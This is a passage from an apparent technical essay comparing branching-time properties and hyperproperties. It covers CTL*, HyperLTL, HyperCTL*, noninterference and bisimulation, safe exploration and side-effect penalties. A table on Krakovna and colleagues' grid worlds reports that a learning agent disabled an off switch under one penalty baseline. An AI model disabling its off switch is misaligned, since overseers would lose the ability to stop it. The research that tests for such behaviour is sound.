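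Lamport changed his mind about one use of possibility properties after learning that Bob Kurshan, whom he considered very reasonable, regularly checked them. Such a check can reveal a mistake in the *model* of a system. A model of a cash machine and its user is wrong if the user in it can never press a button. In a similar example from Wayne, a tool may confirm that a worker process in the "Retry" state always leaves it eventually, but this is trivially true if the process can never enter that state. Lamport now recommends checking mainly that p can happen at least once. Checking that p is always possible would be more informative, but he finds that most people, himself included, spend too little time on such checks, so they are more likely to do the easier one.

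Someone who values a way back can accept part of this. For the traveller, the counterpart of Lamport's requirement for the cash machine is that whenever she tries to go home, she gets there. If the traces record her attempts, this trace property can detect the trap. In a version of Machine B where she can still try in t, some trace contains an attempt without a return. But suppose she can't try in t. Then every attempt that occurs succeeds, and the machine satisfies the property. To exclude this machine, we have to add that an attempt is always possible. Lamport would check that sort of fact about the model, so his reformulation still depends on a claim about what is possible.

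A second reply is that the person may not want a guarantee of the outcome. The bank's customer does want the money once she has pressed the buttons. But a traveller who wants to be free to go home may have no plan to do so, and requiring her to return eventually would rule out staying abroad for good, even if she is content there.

Lamport's point about probability is harder to answer. AG EF p holds even if the only way home depends on a very unlikely event, and a transition system doesn't record whether the traveller or the weather determines the next step. Engineers who build measures of whether options stay open have had to add some of this information.

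### Non-blocking control

Supervisory control theory is a branch of control engineering that Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham founded in the 1980s. It models a machine, some of whose states count as completed tasks. A supervisor can forbid some of the machine's events, such as the opening of a valve, but not others, such as a breakdown. The supervised machine is *non-blocking* if every finite sequence of events it can produce has a continuation that completes a task.

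This can be stated in terms of sequences or states. The sequence version is the observer's possibility, with p for "task completed", and Machines A and B both pass it. The state version, AG EF p, requires a completed task to be reachable from every state the machine can get into, and Machine B fails it. The two versions coincide in the standard theory because it uses deterministic machines, where the events so far determine the state. They can differ when some events are hidden or can lead to more than one state.

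If a supervisor can forbid the loss of the passport, doing so makes Machine B non-blocking by turning it into Machine A. If the loss can't be forbidden, as with a breakdown, no supervisor can make Machine B non-blocking, because the loss can happen in the first state.

### Return conditions in safe exploration

A robot that learns by trying things out may try something it can't undo. Standard exploration algorithms rule this out by assuming an *ergodic* environment, one in which every state is reachable from every other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, observe that most physical systems aren't ergodic. For example, a helicopter can crash while a learner is flying it, and a skier can go down into a valley with no lift back up.

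Their models are Markov decision processes, in which an agent chooses an action in each state and the action fixes the probabilities of the next states. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. An exploration policy π_o is *δ-safe* if some return policy π_r satisfies

E_β E_{π_o} [ probability of reaching the home state from S_T under π_r ] ≥ δ

Here T is the time when someone recalls the agent, S_T is the agent's state at T, and β is the agent's belief about which of several possible environments it is in. In words, if the agent stops exploring at T and heads back, it gets home with probability at least δ.

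Like AG EF p, this condition is about states, but it replaces "from every state" with an average over the states the agent may be in when it is recalled. For the traveller, let g be home. Machine A satisfies the condition even with δ = 1. In Machine B, suppose she has a 1% risk of losing her passport each day and is recalled after ten days. She still has the passport with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, so her stay is safe at δ = 0.9 but not at δ = 0.95.

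The return policy has to be the same for all the environments that the agent considers possible. Moldovan and Abbeel explain why with an example in which the way back leads through one of two states, with equal probability, and the agent doesn't know which. A return route exists in both environments, so AG EF p is true in both, but the agent can't rely on it.

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to work in general. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. They tested it on a simulated rover in a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, where the rover could go down steep slopes but not climb them. Without a safety condition, the rover soon got stuck in a crater, having reduced the uncertainty (entropy) of its height map by 3,214 units. With a strict return condition (δ = 0.98), it learned more because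 it could keep moving, and the reduction was 7,680 units. With δ = 0.70, the reduction was 35,975 units.

A way back is of little use if it is dangerous. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) therefore required the rover both to avoid unsafe states and to be able to return, and found on Martian terrain that neither condition was enough alone. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) also combines the two conditions, by requiring the path back to stay within a given set of states. In CTL, this replaces "some path reaches p" with "some path reaches p and is safe all the way".

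### Relative reachability

The return conditions protect one destination. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted an agent to avoid closing off any states unnecessarily, without a list of the ones that matter. They subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step. It compares the current state c with a baseline state b, which represents how things would otherwise have been:

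d(c; b) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max( R(b; x) − R(c; x), 0 )

The sum runs over all states x in the set S, and R(c; x) measures how easily the agent can reach x from c. In the simplest version, with no discount for delay and no chance events, R(c; x) is 1 if EF x holds in c and 0 otherwise. The penalty is then the fraction of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach.

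Krakovna and colleagues tried three baselines: the starting state, the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted, and the state that would have resulted if it had skipped only its latest action ("stepwise inaction"). They trained simple learning agents in small grid worlds, each designed to provoke one kind of bad behaviour.

| Grid world | Bad behaviour | When relative reachability produced it |
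|---|---|---|
| Sushi | taking a dish off a conveyor belt so that a diner can't eat it | with the starting-state baseline |
| Vase | saving a vase for a reward, then putting it back on the belt to break | with the never-acted baseline, in most versions |
| Box | pushing a box into a corner for a shortcut | never |
| Survival | disabling an off switch | with the never-acted baseline, if the penalty counted only losses |

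A cruder penalty, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, failed in the Box world with every baseline. Moving the box in either direction was irreversible, so both moves incurred the maximum penalty, and the agent took the shortcut. Stepwise inaction avoided the bad behaviour in the first three worlds, but Krakovna and colleagues didn't test their version of it in the Survival world. It can also fail to penalise damage when doing nothing is dangerous. If a car on a winding road would crash whenever the driver did nothing, the baseline is always a crash, so spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty.

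Suppose the traveller in Machine B chooses each step, and the baseline is that she stays in s, from which she can reach all three states. The penalty is 2/3 whether she moves to the trap, t, and can no longer reach s or g, or goes home to g and can no longer reach s or t. In Machine A, the penalty for going home is 1/2. The measure applies the state-based idea behind AG EF p to every possible destination and gives them all equal weight, including the trap. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states by how much people value reaching them. With all the weight on g, the penalty is 1 for entering the trap and 0 for going home.

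*Attainable utility*, proposed by Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli in 2019, builds on relative reachability. It replaces the list of states with a set of reward functions and penalises any change, up or down, in how much of each reward the agent could obtain. In the comparison by Krakovna and colleagues, it did about as well as relative reachability in the Sushi and Box worlds and, with the stepwise baseline, in the Vase world. Suppose the only reward function gives the traveller one point for each day at home, with each later day worth 10% less than the day before. The attainable total is 9 in s, 10 in g and 0 in t. Compared with staying in s, moving to t carries a penalty of 9. Going home carries a penalty of 1, because the measure penalises gains too.

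All these figures are for an agent whose state includes whether the passport is lost. If its state includes only what the postcards show, s and t become a single blank state from which g seems reachable, and both measures give the step into the trap a penalty of zero.

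## Does either class contain the other?

The answer depends on whether we ask which changes of model preserve a property or which language can express it. A change of model *preserves* a property if the old and new models both have it or both lack it. This matters to someone replacing her model of the world. Someone who wants a computer to check the property must also write it as a formula. A notion of sameness that is strict enough for branching-time properties is also strict enough for hyperproperties, but the standard branching-time logics can't express some simple hyperproperties.

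### What bisimulation preserves

A hyperproperty depends only on a model's set of traces. Bisimilar models have the same traces, so replacing a model with a bisimilar one preserves its hyperproperties. By definition, it also preserves its branching-time properties. A replacement that is only trace-equivalent still preserves the hyperproperties but may change the branching-time properties, as when Machine B, with its hidden trap, replaces Machine A.

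This guarantee covers only the labels that the bisimulation compares. Suppose one program copies a secret bit to a public display, and another copies the result of a coin tossed before it started. If the labels show only the display, the two models are identical, although only the first program reveals a secret. A secrecy condition that mentions the secret needs a label for it, and the replacement has to match that label too.

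In the sense used here, no property belongs to both classes, because a hyperproperty holds in both or neither of two trace-equivalent models, while a branching-time property can hold in just one. Together the two classes contain exactly the properties that bisimulation preserves. Many authors use "branching-time" more loosely for any property expressible in CTL or CTL\*. On that usage the classes overlap, because "possible from the start" (EF p) is expressible in CTL and is also a hyperproperty if there is a single starting state.

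Finkbeiner and Rabe (2014), in *The linear-hyper-branching spectrum of temporal logics*, apply the same test to whole logics. They count two models as equivalent for a logic when no formula of the logic is true of one and false of the other. This equivalence is trace equivalence for LTL and also for HyperLTL, because the truth of a HyperLTL formula depends only on the model's set of traces. For CTL\* it is bisimulation. By this standard HyperLTL is still a linear-time logic, and its ability to compare traces is a separate dimension, which the equivalence doesn't measure.

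### What CTL\* can't express

CTL\* is a fairer comparison for HyperLTL than CTL, because CTL can't express some trace properties, such as "eventually always good". CTL\* writes this as A FG good. In CTL, each F or G needs its own path quantifier, and the obvious attempt, AF AG good, is too strong. For example, a tenant is happy in her old flat, may move once, has one bad day when she moves, and is then happy in her new flat for ever. Each of her possible histories is eventually always good. But if she never moves, she never reaches a state from which all continuations are good, because she could still move and have a bad day. AF AG good is therefore false, and no other CTL formula is equivalent to A FG good either. CTL\* thus expresses more than CTL, even though the two logics distinguish the same models.

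Observational determinism, the condition that traces with the same public start look the same to an outside observer throughout, requires a comparison of two paths. One might try to write it in CTL\* with two path quantifiers in a row, as AA φ. Clarkson and colleagues work out what such a formula means:

1. AA φ holds in a state s when A φ holds on every path p from s.
2. A φ describes a state, so whether it holds on p depends only on the first state of p, which is s.
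3. A φ holds in s when φ holds on every path p′ from s.

CTL\* has no names for paths, so φ cannot refer back to p once the second quantifier introduces p′. φ is therefore a condition on p′ alone, and AA φ means the same as A φ.

This rules out only the obvious formula, but Finkbeiner and Rabe show that no CTL\* formula expresses observational determinism. Suppose that some CTL\* formula φ did.

1. For each number i ≥ 1, let Kᵢ be a machine with a single path, which is blank except for a signal at step i. A machine with only one trace satisfies observational determinism, so φ is true of every Kᵢ.
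2. Let n be the number of subformulas of φ. After its first step, each machine is in a state that makes some of them true and the others false, which allows at most 2ⁿ combinations. Among any 2ⁿ + 1 of the machines, two must therefore have the same combination. Call them Kᵢ and Kⱼ.
3. Merge these two at the start, so that the first step leads either into the rest of Kᵢ or into the rest of Kⱼ.
4. The same subformulas are true after the first step on both branches. At its start, the merged machine therefore satisfies the same subformulas as Kᵢ, including φ itself.
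5. But the merged machine has two traces that start alike and show the signal at different times, so it violates observational determinism.

A formula with ten subformulas, for example, must fail on some pair among the first 1,025 machines.

The *modal mu-calculus*, a more powerful branching-time logic, has the same weakness. It adds recursion to the operator "there is a next state where …". For example, it can define the states from which p is reachable as the smallest set that contains every state where p holds and every state with a step into the set. It can express everything that CTL\* can, but Alur, Černý and Zdancewic, in *Preserving Secrecy under Refinement*, prove that it can't express secrecy in general. They call a fact secret if, whatever run of interest has occurred, the observer can't tell whether the fact holds. In the case they use for the proof, the observer sees only that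 time passes, so the fact is secret if, at every moment after the start, it holds on some possible run and fails on another. An automaton with finitely many states can check any mu-calculus condition on the tree of all possible futures. Such an automaton follows each branch separately with limited memory, so it can't compare what holds on distant branches at the same moment.

Finkbeiner and Rabe cite this theorem as a result about observational determinism, which is a different condition. But their merging argument does extend to the mu-calculus. An automaton with finitely many states can't distinguish the remainders of some Kᵢ and Kⱼ, so if it rejects the merged machine, it also rejects a machine whose two branches are identical.

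Clarkson and colleagues note that CTL\* can express observational determinism with self-composition, which runs two copies of the system side by side. Alur and colleagues show that no mu-calculus formula expresses their general definition of secrecy, even on this doubled system.

### What HyperLTL can't express, and HyperCTL\*

HyperLTL doesn't contain CTL\* either. CTL\* can express the property "always recoverable", or AG EF p, but HyperLTL can't, because Machines A and B have the same traces and only Machine A is always recoverable. For the same reason, HyperLTL can't express any other branching-time property, as long as the traces leave out the hidden state.

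HyperCTL\* combines the two logics. It gives names to paths, as HyperLTL does for traces, and allows quantifiers anywhere in a formula, as CTL\* does. A quantifier inside a temporal operator introduces a path that branches off from the current state of the most recently introduced path. AG EF p, for example, becomes

∀π. G ∃π′. F p_π′

which means that at every moment on every path π, some path π′ branches off and reaches p. HyperLTL is the part of HyperCTL\* in which all quantifiers come first. CTL\* is the part that needs only one path name, as Bozzelli, Maubert and Pinchinat (2014), in *Unifying Hyper and Epistemic Temporal Logics*, point out.

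Clarkson and colleagues illustrate the difference from HyperLTL with a short program:

(l := 0 or l := 0) or (l := 1 or l := 1)

Each "or" is a choice that the program makes out of sight. The middle one comes first and settles which value the public variable l will get. The program then chooses between two identical commands, which makes no visible difference. An observer who sees l can infer the outcome of the middle choice but not of the later one. The following formula, in which X means "at the next moment", expresses this:

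∀π. X ∀π′. X (l_π ↔ l_π′)

One step along any path π, the middle choice has just been made. The formula requires every path π′ that continues from there to agree with π on l one step later.

Clarkson and colleagues state that no HyperLTL formula is equivalent to this one. We can see why by comparing the program with another that wastes its first step and only then picks a value:

skip; (l := 0 or l := 1)

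If l starts at 0, both programs have the same two traces, 0, 0, 0, 0, … and 0, 0, 1, 1, …, so every HyperLTL formula has the same truth value for both. But the HyperCTL\* formula is true of the original program and false of the new one, where both values of l are still possible after the first step.

CTL\* can express this condition too. Since l is a single bit, we can write AX (AX l ∨ AX ¬l), which means that after any first step, the possible next states either all have l = 1 or all have l = 0. To find a property that neither HyperLTL nor CTL\* can express, we need a comparison that starts partway through a run and continues indefinitely.

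Finkbeiner and Rabe provide one with a system of three processes. One reads a secret bit, one prints 0 and one prints 1, and a scheduler decides the order. If the scheduler picks each process only when its turn comes, it can let the secret be read first and then print "01" or "10" depending on the bit. If it must fix the whole order in advance, the order reveals nothing about the secret. Both schedulers allow the same traces, so HyperLTL can't distinguish them. HyperCTL\* can, with r for "the secret is about to be read" and o for the output:

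∀π. G ( r_π → ∀π′. ∀π″. G (o_π′ ↔ o_π″) )

Whenever the system is about to read the secret, all paths from that state must show the same output. This allows the output to depend on earlier scheduling decisions but not on anything that happens after the secret enters. CTL\* can't express this condition. In a system that reads its secret only at the start, the condition amounts to observational determinism, and the merging argument applies.

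### Why bisimilar models agree on HyperCTL\* formulas

Although HyperCTL\* can express more than CTL\*, it doesn't need a stricter notion of sameness. Finkbeiner and Rabe prove that bisimilar models satisfy the same HyperCTL\* formulas. Take two bisimilar models, and call a path in one and a path in the other *matched* if the bisimulation matches their states at every position. The proof shows that a formula has the same truth value in both models whenever its path names stand for matched paths. It goes through the ways of building a formula:

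1. A label such as l_π has the same value in both models, because matched states carry the same labels.
2. If two formulas each have the same value in both models, so do their combinations with "not" and "or".
3. "Next" and "until" move forward by the same number of steps on every path, and what remains of two matched paths is still matched.
4. The quantifier ∃π introduces a path from the current state of the latest path. The other model is in a matching state, so it can copy the new path step by step. The two new paths are matched, and the rest of the formula therefore has the same value in both models.

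A complete formula begins with no paths chosen, in starting states that match, so it has the same value in both models.

### Beyond HyperCTL\*

Even HyperCTL\* can't express some hyperproperties. Bozzelli and colleagues give the example "at some moment after the start, no possible run shows p". A HyperLTL formula fixes its traces before it refers to any moment. A HyperCTL\* formula can refer to a moment and then introduce more paths, but these all branch off from the current state, so they don't cover the states that other runs have reached by then. Alur and colleagues' condition requires, among other things, that at every moment some run has the secret fact. That requirement is the negation of Bozzelli and colleagues' example, so HyperCTL\* can't express it either.

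Epistemic temporal logic, which adds "the agent knows that …" to a temporal logic, can express the example. An agent who sees only a clock knows at that moment that p is false. Clarkson and colleagues reported that HyperLTL contains a common logic of this kind, but Bozzelli and colleagues explain that this holds only if the quantifiers are read more generously, so that formulas can introduce extra labels. On the ordinary reading, HyperCTL\* and the epistemic version of CTL\* can each express something that the other can't. Bozzelli and colleagues therefore extend HyperCTL\* with operators for the past and a quantifier over all runs at the current moment. The extended logic contains both, and bisimilar models still satisfy the same formulas.

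*The Hierarchy of Hyperlogics* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2019) orders the main logics by what they can express. Each logic in the table can express everything that the one above it in the same column can, and more.

| Logics for sets of traces | Logics for branching models |
|---|---|
| HyperLTL | HyperCTL\* |
| FO[<, E] | MPL[E] |
| HyperQPTL | HyperQCTL\*, which is equivalent to MSO[E] |
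| S1S[E] | |

The logics with an E in their names are classical logics that quantify over points in time, or sets of them, and can express that two points on different traces belong to the same moment. They can therefore pick a moment first and then consider all traces at that moment. Finkbeiner and Zimmermann (2016), in *The First-Order Logic of Hyperproperties*, had already shown that this makes FO[<, E] stronger than HyperLTL, although the corresponding logics for single traces are equivalent. HyperQPTL and HyperQCTL\* let a formula introduce a label q that isn't part of the model. This makes it possible to express a common deadline for an event a, which HyperLTL can't do:

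∃q. ∀π. F q ∧ (¬q U a_π)

The first appearance of q marks the deadline, which is the same for every trace because q doesn't depend on π. The U ("until") part requires a to happen no later than that. An algorithm can still check any HyperQPTL formula on a finite-state system, but Coenen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this for every S1S[E] formula.

All the logics in the left column refer to a model only through its traces, so trace equivalence preserves whatever they express. Bisimulation doesn't preserve everything that the logics in the right column can express. For example, HyperQCTL\* can put the label q on only one of two identical branches, so it can express that there are at least two, and could distinguish one ferry home from two identical ones.

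Later work has added detail to the left column without changing this order. *Flavors of Quantifiers in Hyperlogics* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) studies formulas that can also quantify over all possible traces, including ones the system doesn't have. Such formulas can require a system to respond to every possible input, not only to those it accepts. If all the trace quantifiers come before the time quantifiers, the logic is exactly as expressive as HyperQPTL. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (2025) places the epistemic version of LTL strictly below FO[<, E], while neither that version nor HyperLTL contains the other. *Complexity of Model Checking Second-Order Hyperproperties on Finite Structures* (2026) concerns an extension of HyperLTL that can quantify over sets of traces. None of these logics can distinguish Machine A from Machine B. No logic can express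 every hyperproperty, because one can list all its formulas one after another, and there are too many hyperproperties to list.

HyperCTL\* can express all four examples in the next table. Trace equivalence preserves the two in the top row, but preserving the two in the bottom row requires bisimulation.

| | CTL\* can express it | CTL\* can't express it |
|---|---|---|
| HyperLTL can express it | Possible from the start: EF p, or ∃π. F p_π | Observational determinism: ∀π. ∀π′. (l_π ↔ l_π′) → G (o_π ↔ o_π′) |
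| HyperLTL can't express it | Always recoverable: AG EF p | Same output on all paths from any state where the system is about to read the secret: ∀π. G (r_π → ∀π′. ∀π″. G (o_π′ ↔ o_π″)) |

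## Is privacy a matter of traces or of branching?

Most definitions of privacy in computer security are hyperproperties, and they are adequate if an observer can only record what a system shows her. If she can also tell that the system has stopped responding, some leaks depend on where the system's runs branch, and no condition on the traces can detect them.

### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced *noninterference* in 1982 for systems with high users, who may handle secrets, and low users, who may not. It requires that deleting all the high users' commands would not change what low users observe. Clarkson and Schneider write this as a hyperproperty with two parts. The system must be deterministic, meaning that its inputs determine its outputs, and for every trace there must be one with the same low events and no high inputs. In a deterministic system, the low inputs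 alone can produce only one result, so low users must see that result whatever the high users do.

Many systems aren't deterministic, for example because several processes run side by side in an unpredictable order. If we drop determinism and keep the other part, we get *noninference*, which Clarkson and colleagues write in HyperLTL as

∀π. ∃π′. (G λ_π′) ∧ π =_L π′

Here λ means that the high input is a fixed dummy value, and =_L means that two traces agree on all low values at every moment. Whatever low users see, they could have seen it without any real high input. *Generalized noninterference*, or GNI, asks for more:

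∀π. ∀π′. ∃π″. π =_H π″ ∧ π′ =_L π″

For any two traces π and π′, a third must combine the high inputs of π with the low values of π′.

Each program in the next table reads a secret bit h and then sets a public variable l. The dummy value of h is 0.

| Program | Possible values of (h, l) | Noninference | GNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| read h; l := h | (0,0), (1,1) | fails | fails |
| read h; if h = 0 then (l := 0 or l := 1) else l := 1 | (0,0), (0,1), (1,1) | passes | fails |
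| read h; (l := h or l := 0 or l := 1) | (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | passes | passes |

Noninference permits the program with the "if", even though an observer who sees l = 0 can conclude that there was no real secret input. If she sees l = 1, she can't tell whether there was one. The program with three options comes from Clarkson and colleagues. It satisfies GNI because either output is possible with either secret, but it violates observational determinism because the output can vary.

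All these conditions are too strict for a password checker, which has to reveal whether a password is correct. Clarkson and colleagues therefore use a weaker form of observational determinism, still a hyperproperty, that compares two runs only if the password was correct in both or incorrect in both.

### What the observer knows

Such conditions limit what an observer can *know*, in the technical sense that a fact holds on every possible run that fits her observations so far. For a fact φ at moment i of a trace t, this means:

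K φ holds at (t, i) when φ holds at (t′, i) for every t′ ∈ T with t[0…i] =_L t′[0…i]

The definition assumes that she knows T, the full set of possible traces, and remembers everything she has seen. This version also assumes she has a clock, because the traces have to match moment by moment. Clarkson and colleagues give another version for an observer who can't tell how long each display lasted.

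GNI ensures that low users learn nothing about the high inputs in this sense. Suppose a low user has watched the trace π′, and take any sequence of high inputs that the system accepts. Some trace π contains those inputs, so GNI guarantees that there is a trace with the same high inputs as π that looks like π′ to her. She therefore can't rule those inputs out. But she may still have evidence about them. If the program with three options picks each equally often, l equals h in two runs out of three, so l is evidence of h's value but never proves it.

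### The access monitor

Focardi and Gorrieri test definitions of this kind on a program that guards two one-bit files, one high and one low. Low users may write to both files but read only the low one. High users may read both but write only to the high one. These rules allow information to flow from low to high but not from high to low.

A system E satisfies *strong nondeterministic noninterference*, or SNNI, when two versions of it, E \ H and E / H, have the same traces. In E \ H nobody performs any high actions, while in E / H high actions can happen but are invisible. SNNI is noninference for systems described by their events. Traces here are finite, and every beginning of a run counts as one.

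If we add a secret high command that stops the monitor for good, the monitor still satisfies SNNI, because a run that the command cuts short looks to low users like the beginning of a longer run. Yet Focardi and Gorrieri point out that a low user learns from every answer that nobody has stopped the monitor so far.

GNI in its HyperLTL form detects this leak without branching. In one trace, the stop command comes at moment 1, and in another, the monitor answers a low user at moment 5. GNI requires a trace with both, and there is none. Like noninference, SNNI hides that high users have acted, but not that they haven't.

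### A leak that no trace shows

Another of Focardi and Gorrieri's examples is harder for trace-based definitions to handle. A process silently chooses either to offer the low action l at once or to wait for the high action h and then offer l.

A pharmacist has to hand over some medicine (l) and may get a confidential call from a doctor (h). A *committed* pharmacist makes a silent decision either to hand over the medicine on request or to do so only after the call. A *flexible* pharmacist also takes a moment, but then hands over the medicine on request, whether or not the call has come. Both pharmacists have the same two complete histories, "medicine" and "call, medicine", so every hyperproperty of these traces holds for both pharmacists or for neither.

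But if the doctor never calls, the flexible pharmacist's patient can still get her medicine, while the committed pharmacist's patient may wait forever. A patient who can tell that she will never be served learns that the doctor hasn't called.

To detect the difference, Focardi and Gorrieri replace trace equivalence in SNNI with *weak bisimulation*. This works like ordinary bisimulation, except that a visible step may come with silent steps before or after it, and any number of silent steps, or none, can answer a silent step. A system satisfies BSNNI, the bisimulation-based version of SNNI, when E \ H and E / H are weakly bisimilar. The committed pharmacist fails:

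1. In E \ H there are no calls. The pharmacist can silently get into a state of waiting for one, and the medicine then never comes.
2. E / H has to answer with silent steps that lead to a matching state. But there the call can always happen unseen, so the medicine is still possible in every state that silent steps can reach.
3. No state matches, so the two versions aren't weakly bisimilar.

The flexible pharmacist passes, because the medicine is available both before and after the call. Two models with the same traces can therefore differ in whether they satisfy BSNNI. Focardi and Gorrieri prove that weakly bisimilar models never differ in this way, which makes BSNNI a branching-time property in the sense used here. Clarkson and Schneider classify definitions based on bisimulation as hyperproperties, but they put more information into each state of a trace than Focardi and Gorrieri do.

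### Malicious programs on the high side

BSNNI compares a system without high activity to one in which high actions are unrestricted. A malicious program could instead perform some high actions and withhold others. The original monitor, for example, takes a write request and its value as separate messages. If a high program sends the request but withholds the value, the monitor waits and low users get no answers.

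*Bisimulation-based nondeducibility on compositions*, or BNDC, covers such cases. It requires the low view to be the same whatever program Π is running on the high side:

E / H ≈ (E | Π) \ H for every high program Π

Here ≈ stands for weak bisimilarity, and E | Π is the system E running together with Π. Considering every Π adds nothing to a trace-based test. For every Π, the low traces of E | Π include all those of E \ H and are all among those of E / H. So if E \ H and E / H have the same low traces, E | Π has those same traces too.

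Focardi and Gorrieri compare five versions of the monitor. NNI is the weakest test in the table. It is like SNNI but checks only high inputs, not whether high users accept the system's outputs.

| Version of the monitor | NNI | SNNI | BSNNI | BNDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Original | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| 2. High users may write to the low file | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| 3. High users must accept a signal after each low write to the high file | passes | fails | fails | fails |
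| 4. Secret stop command | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| 5. Answers stored in buffers, write requests sent as one message | passes | passes | passes | passes |

In version 3, a low user who manages to write to the high file twice knows that a high user accepted the signal between the two writes.

### Can anyone observe silence?

A defender of trace-based definitions can object that no finite wait proves that a system has stopped. Focardi and Gorrieri accept that a low user can never conclude that the stop command has happened, because the monitor may just be slow.

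They reply by using blocked monitors to send messages, with three copies of the original monitor numbered 0, 1 and 2. A high program, the sender, can block a copy by withholding a value and unblock it by supplying the value later. To send a bit, the sender keeps copies 0 and 1 blocked, then unblocks the one whose number matches the bit. The receiver, a low program, tries to read from both and takes the number of the one that responds as the bit. Copy 2 and two legitimate channels from low to high synchronize the programs. Focardi and Gorrieri's checking tool, CoSeC, can confirm that the whole system is weakly bisimilar to a process that may first output some random bits and then passes every bit from high to low without error.

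This answers much of the objection, because the receiver only waits to see which of two copies responds and never has to recognise silence. But the construction depends on blocks that the sender can lift, so it doesn't show that anyone could send a stream of messages with the permanent stop command.

It also shows a weakness in SNNI. Any sequence of output bits could be initial noise, so every low trace of the combined system is possible without a sender, and the system satisfies SNNI. A receiver who got a thousand bits of readable text still wouldn't *know*, in the technical sense, that any of it came from the sender. The system does not satisfy BSNNI, because without a sender it can permanently stop producing output.

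### What the finer tests cost and reject

*Failure equivalence* detects refusals without requiring full bisimulation. It records, along with each trace, which actions the system may refuse after it. This is enough to detect both the stop command and the committed pharmacist. Focardi and Gorrieri decided against it partly because, in its usual form, it handles endless internal activity badly. If the monitor with the stop command also has an internal backup routine that can repeat forever, it passes the failure-based test. Another reason was the computation required. For finite systems, an algorithm can check weak bisimilarity in polynomial time, even though it is the finer test, while checking trace or failure equivalence is PSPACE-complete, so no polynomial-time method is likely to exist.

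Bisimulation may also reject too many systems. In one of Focardi and Gorrieri's examples, which resembles Milner's vending machines, the machine normally commits to tea or coffee when it takes the coin, but after a secret high action it offers both. BSNNI rejects this machine, while a failure-based test that disregards endless internal activity accepts it. Anything a customer can observe after the high action, including a refusal, she could also observe without it, so she can never prove that it happened. To tell the difference, she would have to copy the machine after paying and ask one copy for tea and the other for coffee. Still, the rejection is not clearly a false alarm, because a customer whose choice is refused can conclude that the high action has *not* happened.

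BNDC is harder to check than BSNNI because it refers to every possible high program. Focardi and Rossi, in *Information Flow Security in Dynamic Contexts*, propose a stricter condition that can be checked in polynomial time. *Persistent BNDC* requires every reachable state of the system to satisfy BNDC. One of their examples satisfies BNDC but not persistent BNDC. The process starts with a low action l₁ and then takes one of two branches. On one branch, it waits for the high action h before it offers the low action l₂. On the other, it silently decides whether to offer l₂ or stop. Whatever the high users do, an observer may or may not see l₂ after l₁, so the process satisfies BNDC. But once it has taken the branch with h, l₂ depends on h, so that state does not satisfy BNDC. This matters for programs that move between computers while they are running, since the new host may receive one in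 an insecure state.

### Observers who can undo steps

*Noninterference Analysis of Reversible Systems* (Esposito, Aldini and colleagues, 2023) considers systems whose steps can be reversed. It describes a health database with three ways to log in: a password, single sign-on and two-factor authentication. The database never uses data submitted after a password login to train a machine-learning model. It may use data submitted after the other two, more secure logins, but users mustn't find out whether it used theirs. To hide this, the database sometimes requires a secure login without using the data.

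The system satisfies both BSNNI and BNDC, but its two routes to a secure login have different structures. When the database is going to use the data, a single high step informs the learning module and settles which secure method the user gets. The decoy route takes two silent steps, one that rules out the password and one that picks the method. Users can't see this difference as long as the system only moves forward. If steps can be undone, going back along the decoy route can lead to a stage that the other route lacks, where both secure methods are still possible but the password is not.

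*Branching bisimulation* detects the difference because it also restricts the states that a system may pass through silently while matching a step. Esposito and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem that branching bisimulation is equivalent to a form of weak bisimulation in which the two systems must match each other's steps both backwards and forwards. For a system with n states and m steps, the best algorithm they cite for branching bisimilarity takes time proportional to m log n, compared with n²m log n for weak bisimilarity. They concede that the test may be too strict when nothing can be undone, since the database then has no practical leak. *Noninterference Analysis of Irreversible Systems and Reversible Systems* (Esposito, Aldini and Bernardo, 2025) extends the approach to systems with probabilities.

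### The cooperative scheduler

*Safe Equivalences for Security Properties*, by Alvim, Andrés and colleagues, raises an objection that a finer equivalence doesn't resolve. A common way to test for secrecy is to run a system with two different secrets and check that the two versions are equivalent. Suppose a process sends a secret, either a or b, to one of three receivers chosen by a scheduler. One receiver always prints a, another always prints b, and the third prints the secret.

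The system can print a or b whatever the secret is, and the two versions are bisimilar. But if the scheduler always chooses the third receiver, the output is the secret. The equivalence check misses this leak because it allows a different choice of receiver in each version. When the third receiver prints a in one version, the other version can match that step with the receiver that always prints a. In effect, the check assumes that the scheduler's choices can depend on the secret and are made to hide it.

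The program that sets l to h, 0 or 1 has the same weakness. It satisfies GNI, but Clarkson and colleagues warn that an adversary who can influence the choice of value could make the program leak the secret.

Alvim and colleagues fix this by recording which components take part in each step. The versions then have different traces, because the third receiver prints a in one and b in the other. Their *safe bisimulation* similarly requires the two versions to match each other's steps under the same scheduling choices. They also restrict schedulers to choices that don't depend on secrets. A scheduler with too much information can also make a test too strict. In *Making Random Choices Invisible to the Scheduler*, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2007) note that even "obviously correct" protocols fail if the scheduler can reveal the outcomes of their random choices.

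### Secrets created midway

For some questions about secrets, branching matters even if the observer has no special powers. Coenen and colleagues give a HyperCTL\* formula for the property that a system can generate a new secret while it is running. With P for the public values and S for the secret ones, it says

∃π. F ∃π′. G (P_π = P_π′) ∧ X (S_π ≠ S_π′)

Some path π has a point where another path π′ branches off. The two look the same to a public observer from then on, but their secret values differ at the next step.

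Suppose two banks each issue a secret PIN, either 0 or 1, at moment 2, and the public display is always blank. Bank A draws the PIN between moments 1 and 2. Bank B draws it between moments 0 and 1 and keeps it in hidden memory until moment 2. If the traces record the PIN only from the moment it is issued, both banks have the same two traces.

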